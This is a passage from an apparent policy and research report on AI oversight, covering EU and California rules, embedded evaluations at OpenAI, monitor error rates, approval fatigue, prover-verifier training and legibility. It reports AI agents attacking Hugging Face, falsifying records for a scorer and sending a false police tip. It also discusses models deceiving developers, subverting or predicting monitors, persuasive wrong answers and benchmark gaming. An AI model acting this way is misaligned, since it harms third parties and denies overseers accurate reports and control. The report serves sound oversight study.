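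In the European Union's AI Act, the rules on understanding AI apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires providers to make the systems transparent enough for those organisations to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

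In this report's terms, Article 12 is about auditability. Articles 13 and 14 are closer to legibility because they specify who must understand the system and for what purpose.

Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affected them. The organisation that made the decision must answer. A bank that rejects an applicant may know only the reason its supplier's software gives, and the article does not require anyone to test whether that is the real reason.

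The Act set these rules to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that contains Articles 12 to 14, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The amended text gives the dates that apply. Regardless of the date, the articles would not have covered the false tip, because an agent doing made-up tasks for its own developer isn't on the high-risk list.

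The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of what people use the model for. All developers must publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most powerful models (by default, models trained with more than 10^25 calculations) must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that the company manages these risks properly. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. It can also demand access to a model and its source code for an evaluation, and appoint independent experts to carry it out, whereas outside investigators at OpenAI had no comparable right.

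California's SB 53 mainly regulates what AI developers publish. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It sends quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. Help Net Security notes that developers' public documents don't identify who is responsible for preparing them.

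The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

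The false tip to the Philadelphia police meets none of these conditions. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer. Nobody was hurt, but agents falsified records that they expected a scorer to read. OpenAI had designed the test to make agents exploit software, which is not obviously the same as eliciting deception, and lawyers could dispute whether the risk was catastrophic.

The reporting deadlines also start only once the developer knows about the incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred. A developer that doesn't read its transcripts can therefore take months to report an incident without missing a deadline. Requiring developers to search for incidents would close this gap, but the rule would have to specify how thorough the search must be.

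China's framework comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Under the first version, published in 2024, developers should explain their systems' internal structure and reasoning logic in a way that accurately reflects how the systems produce results. This goes further than anything in the American laws, and it is hard to see how any developer of a large language model could fully meet it today. The framework is only guidance, but China's binding rules require many providers of public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

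In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### What each level of access reveals

Evaluators who visit a company still have to agree with the company on what they may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

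Black-box tests can prove that a model is able to do something bad, but not that it isn't. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a certain sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion such sequences. An auditor who tested a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all.

An auditor with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the chance of a bad output, then change the input in the most promising direction. This can greatly shorten the search, although it works badly if the trigger has no effect until all three words are in place. If a model refuses dangerous requests, the auditor can also retrain it briefly on a few examples of compliance. If it then gives expert answers, it probably already had the knowledge, and anyone who steals the weights could extract it the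 same way.

The chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The model writes it as text, but a developer can withhold it from outsiders or show them only a summary. Apollo Research calls reading the chain of thought a primary method for detecting whether a model has recognised a test, and notes that evaluators see it only when developers choose to share it.

Even complete white-box access reveals little about the company. Nothing in the weights could have told an auditor that OpenAI's staff noticed a message board in June and let the test continue. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts the information an auditor might want into four kinds:

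- structural, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and the design of safeguards
- operational, such as staff interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, code and the monitoring systems themselves

The first two mostly describe how things are supposed to work. An auditor with only these could confirm that OpenAI had a procedure for handling alarms. The auditor would need incident records and interviews to learn how staff had used it on June 27, and the logs to find out whether the alarm had been justified.

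Interviews with employees are useful partly because auditors don't always know which records to request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees can be mistaken or reluctant to embarrass their colleagues, so a careful auditor will look for a record that confirms what they say.

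### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The harm it can do in that time depends partly on what permissions the company gives it and how the company monitors it, which evaluators can't learn from the model's answers to test questions.

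In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommends that these evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of models. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' promise, but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried no weight in decisions.

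Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. One advantage over a general inspection is that readers of the report can see which claims the evaluators tested. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the method to the monitors that watch agents inside a company. They exclude sandboxes and other barriers, and ask whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident properly.

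They propose six claims. The first is coverage, which means that monitors operate wherever the company uses models internally. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving roughly 30 minutes later. But its monitors did not cover the cybersecurity test that agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator would therefore want a list of every setting in which agents run before looking at the percentage for any one of them.

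The second claim is that monitors would detect a rogue deployment, meaning a model running inside the company but outside its control. Evaluators can stage such attempts and count how many the monitor catches. A monitor that catches all 30 staged attempts could still miss nearly 10% of similar ones, because a monitor with that miss rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. Real attempts may also be subtler than staged ones. Help Net Security points out that when a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them.

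The third claim is that the monitors are trusted, which in this field generally means there is good reason to think the monitors themselves won't work against their operators. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the monitor and the agent come from the same training run, a fault that makes the agent misbehave might also make the monitor overlook the misbehaviour. An evaluator could check how the developer chose its monitors and whether another developer's model flags the same transcripts.

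On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for its first embedded assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR can set its own priorities within that run. The interpretability company Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this arrangement to contract work.

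The fourth organisation, the nonprofit Transluce, published unusually clear terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, many old transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They take no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish those requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

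Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. About 95% of the agents in this summer's Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model. If Transluce had found the same behaviour under these terms, the unredacted report would have gone to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce couldn't have told the public.

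A different constraint applies to Apollo Research, which can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might mention that a monitor was off for a month. If there is no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the employee said. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

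These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees an evaluator would most want to hear from.

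OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme deserves credit because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but still says it fails to meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. The pilots give outsiders more time than METR's investigators had in August, and they begin before anything has gone wrong. But OpenAI still decides what each organisation may examine, so the public can't treat a clean report as covering the whole company.

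Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how training shaped a model. In what it calls a training-run assessment, evaluators look at versions saved during training, the tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Such an assessment could check OpenAI's own finding that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, and might have caught the problem during training.

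### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Details of a model's training data and methods are valuable to competitors. Copies of the weights, or a precise account of how a monitor works, could help an attacker. Transcripts may contain users' medical questions, business plans or passwords.

AI adds a less familiar reason to limit public disclosure. A detailed description of a company's monitoring could end up in the next model's training data and lead that model to reason less openly, as happened in the experiment by Anwar and colleagues.

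Confidential access is a good answer to most of these problems. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through controlled interfaces or in secure rooms, under legal agreements that penalise leaks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* acknowledges that technical access improves an audit but increases security risks, and suggests giving different auditors different levels of access and limiting how long they keep it. An auditor might publish that a monitor missed 12 of 60 staged attacks while telling only the developer which ones. For private conversations, the developer can remove identifying details before the auditor reads them, or use transcripts from people who have agreed to share them.

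The law already contains versions of this compromise. SB 53 lets developers cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. EU officials who receive confidential information under the AI Act must protect it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers recommend a similar division for data about internal agents. Public reports would contain redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would hold the complete records.

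When a developer shares information confidentially with an auditor, the public still has to trust that the auditor is competent and would speak up about problems. That is easier if the developer didn't choose the auditor and can't end the arrangement. In Rost's view, even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem of a model that can detect when it is being tested.

Confidential access also doesn't help everyone. It could have helped Wisconsin's Supreme Court in the COMPAS case, because an independent expert could have examined the secret formula and told the judges whether it worked. But a defendant who wants to show that a score was based on someone else's criminal record has to see the inputs, whatever the expert says about the formula.

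## How much human overseers can read, and what happens when AI reads for them

An auditor with access to every transcript still has to choose which ones to read. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts in a month, and 100 of them contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 transcripts. The company's staff therefore receive 10,089 transcripts, of which only 90 are real cases. The table shows how their workload changes with the false-alarm rate if the monitor always catches the same 90.

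| False-alarm rate | Flagged transcripts | Share that are real cases | Reading time for one person, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,080 | 0.09% | 8 years |
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 4.5 weeks |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 4 days |

Most flags are false alarms because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by about ten thousand to one. Catching all 100 bad transcripts would add only ten more flags. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to roughly the rate of misbehaviour.

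A company can reduce false alarms by having a slower, more careful monitor recheck whatever a quick one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for this setup in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the recheck cut this to 0.4%. But the recheck also let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the recheck could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At the reported rates, a million actions that included 100 dangerous ones would produce about 4,080 alarms and 17 misses.

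Anthropic has the agent respond to those alarms first, so people don't have to read them all. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. This works because a wrong block usually means only that the agent has to try again. The same approach wouldn't help an investigator who has to decide whether a flagged transcript shows real misconduct.

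### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and once in each session it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

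The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Still, the testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the classifier.

In the same study, tired testers added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

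People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans must be matters of taste, but the rejections suggest that users do read plans. A company might therefore make better use of limited human attention by asking for approval once, at the planning stage, though it would still need a way to notice when the agent departs from the plan.

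Experienced users are more likely to give up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching for a reason to step in.

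That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic also found that, when its customers built agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

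### What people need in order to notice an error

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out a meaningful signal from background noise. An overseer can detect a problem only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment.

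Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on the screen, and its meaning was clear, so most of them probably failed to notice it. Explaining each command better would help people interpret it but might do little for someone who has stopped reading.

Explanations have a mixed record even when people read them. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing job candidates in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice. In another study they cite, doctors who weren't X-ray specialists benefited from explained advice when it was correct. The first result matters more for oversight, because an overseer's job is to catch bad advice.

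*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example of information that is available but of little use. Researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. A user with a map might be able to check the answer in less time than it takes to read the log.

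But checking the answer isn't always enough. Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the allowed margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

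Someone who knows what to look for can check some methods at a glance. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't alternate, something went wrong before the agent labelled anything. But the plot can still look right when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen if the agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

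Passi and Singh argue that developers should show users a few cues while there is still time to act, instead of a scrolling record of everything the agent does. In their view, most products let users intervene, for example with a pause button, but don't give them the knowledge to decide when to do so. Users may then take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. More reliable agents can make this worse, because people become complacent when an agent is nearly always right.

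### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also make the overseer's job easier by training the model to produce work that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions. A much weaker one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it. Training repeats three steps:

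1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the convincing wrong ones, to the verifier's next round of training, so that the same trick is less likely to work again.

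With perfect training, the helpful prover would always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, which Kirchner and colleagues call completeness. The verifier would also reject every incorrect solution, however cleverly a prover of the same kind had written it, which they call soundness. Real models come close to completeness and soundness but don't fully achieve them.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When a model was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised solutions. A model trained to write correct solutions that the small model could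 check solved substantially more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original's.

The model would have solved even more problems without the game, which kept only about half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), puts it at 60% of problems correct with the game, against 80% with training for correctness alone.

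Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution for a weaker verifier. The translator is meant to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. It scored 56.9% on test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a model trained with the older kind of game. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, because the game-trained model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used small models and did not test whether people could check the translations more easily.

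This kind of translation has to preserve the solver's answer but need not preserve its reasons. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to accept the answer, but an investigator asking why an agent broke into a server would learn little from it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on checking models' outputs either uses the checking to train a model or assumes the checker makes no mistakes. People reviewing a finished answer do make mistakes, and a low average error rate is weaker protection than a limit on errors that holds whatever the model writes. A reviewer might accept only 1% of typical bad proofs but nearly all bad proofs of one unusual kind. Rewarding a model for convincing the reviewer can push it towards producing that kind.

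### Training that makes errors persuasive

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can be wrong. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

A developer who looks only at approval can choose a more persuasive model over a more accurate one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and people approve 95% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%. If training raises its accuracy to 70%, approval rises to 75.5%. If training instead leaves accuracy at 60% but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that people approve 70% of them, approval rises to 85%.

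Kirchner and colleagues created an extreme case of this, using a verifier instead of human raters. They rewarded provers for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, and counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Verifiers ten times larger resisted every attack after the first round, within the training time allowed.

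Some of the tricks seem to work on people too. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones often had a single error in otherwise correct reasoning, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of the later solutions, although this was a pilot study with flaws in its design.

The prover-verifier game protects against persuasive errors by teaching the verifier to recognise them, which requires researchers to have the correct answers. Nobody has an answer key for questions such as whether two companies should merge. For these, human approval may be the only training signal available, and a reviewer who later checks the model's advice may be open to the same kinds of persuasion as the people who rated its answers during training.

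### What to know before trusting a monitor

Since people can read so few transcripts, AI monitors have to read most of them, and overseers need to know how far to trust those monitors. Staff can measure false alarms fairly easily by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts, but misses are much harder to measure. The ten missed cases in the million transcripts are somewhere among the roughly 990,000 that the monitor passed, so someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one.

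The company therefore has to test the monitor on transcripts it already knows are bad. It can stage some of these, as embedded evaluators might. It can also collect real cases, as Anthropic did for its set of 52, but these include only misbehaviour that a person or system detected.

An overseer can learn more from the kinds of cases a monitor misses than from the miss rate alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might count this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A company that knows about this weakness can require explicit permission for that action, a fix it couldn't work out from the classifier's 17% miss rate alone.

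What the monitor reads also matters. Anthropic's classifier, itself a Claude model, sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's prose, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its tool requests, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

This seems to conflict with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that weak monitors oversaw strong agents better, and gained more from extra computation on each case, when they could read the chain of thought. But the best material for a monitor depends on what it has to decide. It mainly needs the user's words to judge whether the user authorised an action, and the agent's opinion may distract it, but it may need the agent's reasoning to judge whether the agent meant to cheat. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary for this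 reason.

A monitor's miss rate on ordinary cases may also underestimate how often it misses agents that are trying to hide, because determined attacks can get past monitors.

### Monitors that fail together

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of the same 100 bad transcripts. About one transcript will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but all ten will if they miss the same ones. Each monitor's own miss rate is 10% in both cases, so the overseer should also measure how many of one monitor's misses the other catches. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, people caught 5% of the classifier's misses, well below their overall rate of 13.6%.

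Monitors that are copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and an agent that is also a copy may be able to predict them. Kirchner and colleagues saw possible signs of this when they used a verifier as large as the prover. The verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspect that the sneaky prover could more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power also worked badly, perhaps because the solutions were too hard for it to check.

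If this holds for agents, the best monitor differs from the agent but can still understand its work. Another developer's model may still share some of the agent's faults, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. Using it may also mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. To test whether two monitors fail independently, an overseer can give both the same transcripts known to contain bad behaviour and compare which ones each misses.

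### Summaries of summaries

Even with no false alarms, someone would have to read the 90 transcripts the monitor caught, and one agent's transcript can take a person weeks to read. In practice, one model may flag the transcripts, a second summarise them and a third combine the summaries into a report. If each model passes on 90% of the facts that would affect a person's decision, the report will contain about 73% of them.

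AI summaries may omit some kinds of facts more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agent's point of view when it summarised transcripts for the investigators at OpenAI. The facts omitted by a model that does this will mostly be ones that make the agent look bad, and passing its summary to another model won't recover them.

Someone who sees only the final report can disagree with it but has no evidence to support a different conclusion. To judge independently, that person needs to see some of the evidence without relying on the same models, for example by reading the transcripts behind randomly chosen summaries. If one summary in ten omits something decisive, a person who checks 50 has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one omission. If only one in a thousand does, the chance is about 5%. Random checks can therefore show whether the AI readers are generally reliable, but they provide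 little evidence about whether the readers are right about one especially important transcript.

For an important case, the overseer could ask two models to argue for opposite conclusions and support their claims with passages from the transcript. Kirchner and colleagues review research on such debates, which has had mixed results. One study found that debate did not make people more accurate when they had little time. In another, people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In most of these experiments, people answered questions about a short story, and the debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations. People can check a quotation, but a transcript may have no single passage that reveals what an agent was trying to do.

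When AI does most of the reading, people spend less time overseeing agents and more time overseeing the monitors. Gaube and colleagues would call much of this systemic oversight, which means looking for problems across many cases so that someone can redesign or retrain the system. It still requires people who can read a raw transcript and recognise what a monitor has missed. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, citing research on this risk among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. Regularly checking the original transcripts would help staff keep that skill, but only if the company gives them enough time to read properly.

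## What is lost or distorted when systems are made readable

Staff who rarely read raw transcripts know their agents mainly through flags, scores and summaries, much as German foresters once came to know their forests through tables. Scott tells the foresters' story as a warning.

### The forest and the count

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests could yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot side by side, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, then subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started with to get the count. Mathematicians worked out how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

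The tables left out whatever brought in no revenue, such as the leaves villagers fed to their cattle, the bark they used for medicines, the undergrowth and the insects. This did little harm until foresters began to plant forests that suited the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees the same age. Villagers lost their grazing and medicines. The first crop of timber, which could take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that few foresters wanted to go back to mixed woods.

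The second crop grew much worse than the first. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production within two or three generations. The first spruces had apparently been living off soil that the old forest had built up, and with the dead wood and litter gone, little replenished it. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes for the missing birds and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies.

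The same thing can happen wherever someone manages a complicated thing by a simple measure:

1. An overseer chooses a measure that captures part of what matters.
2. The overseer rewards whatever scores well.
3. The thing changes to fit the measure, and the parts it ignores get worse.
4. If the score depended on those parts, it eventually falls too.

Beckmann's nails involved only the first step. The whole process is dangerous because of the delay before the last step, since the tables looked best during the eighty years when the damage was building up.

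### Benchmarks, checklists and disclosures

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in some field, and its developer trains it on the answers to half of a 200-question benchmark. The model will get those 100 right and about 60 of the others, so its score rises to 80% although it has learned nothing else. The startup founder Siméon Campos warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that AI companies could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. If a law restricted models that scored well on a hacking test, a company could game the test by training its model to fail.

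This is less serious than what happened to the forest. A regulator can write 200 new questions and discover the true score of 60% within days, but the foresters had to wait for a second crop. The leaked answers also made the score wrong without making the model worse. The forest is a closer comparison when a measure guides all of training. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct maths answers, nothing in the training kept its solutions readable.

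A checklist has a different weakness, because it turns a question of degree into a yes or no. A hospital that had to meet the six conditions of Konrad and colleagues, for example, could tick the box for monitoring by having someone glance at ten outputs a month, and it would gain no credit for checking more. An inspector could make the item harder to satisfy with so little effort by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the hospital catches.

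Disclosure requirements can push companies to say less. According to ZURB, a design company, Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI developers on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps. Meta showed no evidence of a plan. Legal caution may partly explain these results. A lawyer told TechCrunch that an overly specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it. A customer's lawyer can check "we will cut off network access within ten minutes" much more easily than "we will respond promptly".

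A law that demands a plan and punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to write vague plans. Staff may have a better plan internally, in which case the vagueness only limits what the public can see, but the public can't tell whether such a plan exists. Asking a company to report what happened in its last containment drill would avoid much of this problem, because an accurate account of the past doesn't commit the company to anything.

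### Judgement that resists being written down

Such measures simplify something an overseer could describe better with more effort. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2022 that some good judgement can't be written out as steps at all, so demanding explicit reasons can make reasoning worse.

Kulveit's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its tree search explores how the game might continue, and a person can follow any continuation move by move. Its neural network estimates how promising a position is, drawing on a huge number of earlier games, but its output includes no reasons for the estimate. If a spectator asked why AlphaGo had made a move, the program could display some continuations, but not why the network rated the resulting positions so highly. Engineers could also program it to search for a few continuations that happened to match the network's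 estimate. The spectator might find these convincing and still learn very little about how the program had chosen the move.

Kulveit thinks human experts similarly make many of their decisions by trained intuition and come up with the justifications through a separate process. One sign of this is that experts often don't change their minds when their stated reasons turn out to be wrong. A Go master who played only the moves easiest to justify would play worse.

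People can also abandon a good judgement because they defend it badly. In one of Kulveit's examples, someone doubts that a productivity system would help an acquaintance. When pressed for reasons, this person cites research from Twitter, hears that the studies are weak, and gives in. A better answer would have been that the doubt came from meeting about a hundred similar people, and that such hunches had been right more than half the time. This answer still gives the listener no chain of reasoning, but it offers some basis for deciding how much to trust the hunch.

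Critics replied that Go is an unusually favourable case for intuition, because a master has won many games that anyone can look up, while nobody has a comparable record of preventing AI disasters. One answer was that people can judge researchers by their past results, which is harder than checking a chess player's record but about as hard as assessing high-level mathematics. But this comparison partly supports the critics, because mathematicians accept a theorem after someone has checked the proof, however good its author's intuition.

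A program can also defend a move without explaining it, by letting the doubter play the alternative and then winning. This takes much more computation and leaves the doubter to work out why the alternative was worse. Overseers can do something similar with an AI agent by rerunning it in a simulation with a different instruction, but not for decisions whose results take years to appear.

An AI company could apply Kulveit's advice to a reviewer who is good at spotting bad transcripts but can't say how. Suppose colleagues investigate 20 of the reviewer's hunches and 17 prove right. Someone guessing with a 50% chance of being right each time would do this well only about once in 780 attempts, so the company should keep listening to the reviewer. This test depends on the company having found out the truth in those 20 cases. It has no such record for a hunch that the next model will try to take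 over its servers, so the critics are right to ask for an argument or a prediction in that case. Kulveit thinks society would probably benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and objects mainly to making it a norm for everyone.

### Wei Dai on problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applied the idea of legibility to safety problems instead of systems. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand. An illegible one is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument goes as follows:

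1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to allow its deployment, while a problem they can see appears unsolved.
2. They may well go ahead while a problem they can't see is unsolved.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

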